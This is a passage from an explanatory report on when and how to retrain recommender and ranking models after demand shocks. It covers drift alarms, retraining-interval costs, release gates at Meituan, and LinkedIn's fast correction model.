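2. If the share of unusual bookings stays above a chosen threshold for long enough, the causal forest uses those bookings as its "after" data and looks for changes in purchase behaviour.

This saves engineers from guessing when the shock began. The scan covers only inputs, though, so if customers kept booking the same trips but stopped buying extras, the first stage would detect nothing and the forest would never run. A working system would need a second trigger based on accuracy. The first stage can also react to harmless changes, as the detectors in Lee's supply-chain study did.

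### Alarms and timetables

Retraining only when an alarm goes off saves money in quiet periods, when a new model would barely improve on the old one. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes the decision as a balance between the cost of retraining, κ, and the cost of using an old model. If the daily loss grows by a for each day since the last retraining, retraining every T days costs an average of κ/T + aT/2 per day, which is lowest at T = √(2κ/a). With κ = $800 and a = $100, the best interval is four days. If a shock makes the loss grow 16 times as fast, the best interval falls to one day.

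Retraining only when an alarm detects a shock can be slower than retraining on a fixed schedule, because the alarm needs time to gather evidence. If the alarm needs three days of unusual data and the company needs two more days to train and release a model, the new model arrives on day five. With daily retraining and the same two-day delay, a model trained on one day of the shock arrives on day three. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared such policies and found that a fixed schedule was more robust than reactive triggers when the delay was long. The ranking of the policies also changed when the model was updated on every new example between retrainings.

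*Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that continuous updating makes a system vulnerable to failures in the data stream and slows development. A team that compares six versions of its model online needs six sets of expensive machines to keep them all up to date. Very fresh data can also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues mention that a user may take days to buy an item, so a model trained too early may treat a slow decision as a rejection.

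Safety checks can also block a needed update. *HMAF* (2026) describes an advertising system at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services platform, that retrains a ranking network daily but releases it only if its offline accuracy is within 5% of the current model's. This protects customers from faulty updates and keeps a working model as a fallback. But retraining after a shock should produce a model much better than the old one, and the rule, taken literally, would block that model too unless someone overrode it.

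### Fallbacks while the model catches up

Companies have documented few emergency measures beyond Instacart's adjustable threshold and Stitch Fix's reliance on its stylists. Among other untested fixes, Garg and colleagues propose pricing rules based on expert knowledge that could take over after an alarm.

LinkedIn uses recent popularity as a permanent correction instead of an emergency list. *LiRank* describes a small model that trains every eight hours on the latest likes and clicks and learns how far the main model's predictions are off for each post. The system adds the two scores before converting them into a probability:

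p = σ(main score + correction).

Suppose the main model gives an item a 1% chance of a click, a log-odds score of −4.6, but recent data suggests 10%, a score of −2.2. Adding 2.4 to the main model's score corrects it. Unlike a bestseller list, this preserves the differences the main model predicts between users. A shop could use this method to rank masks higher within hours, without waiting for a full retraining.

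The correction can only learn about items that people see, so LinkedIn combines it with an algorithm that deliberately shows some items whose appeal is uncertain. Together they raised the number of engaged daily users by 0.17%.
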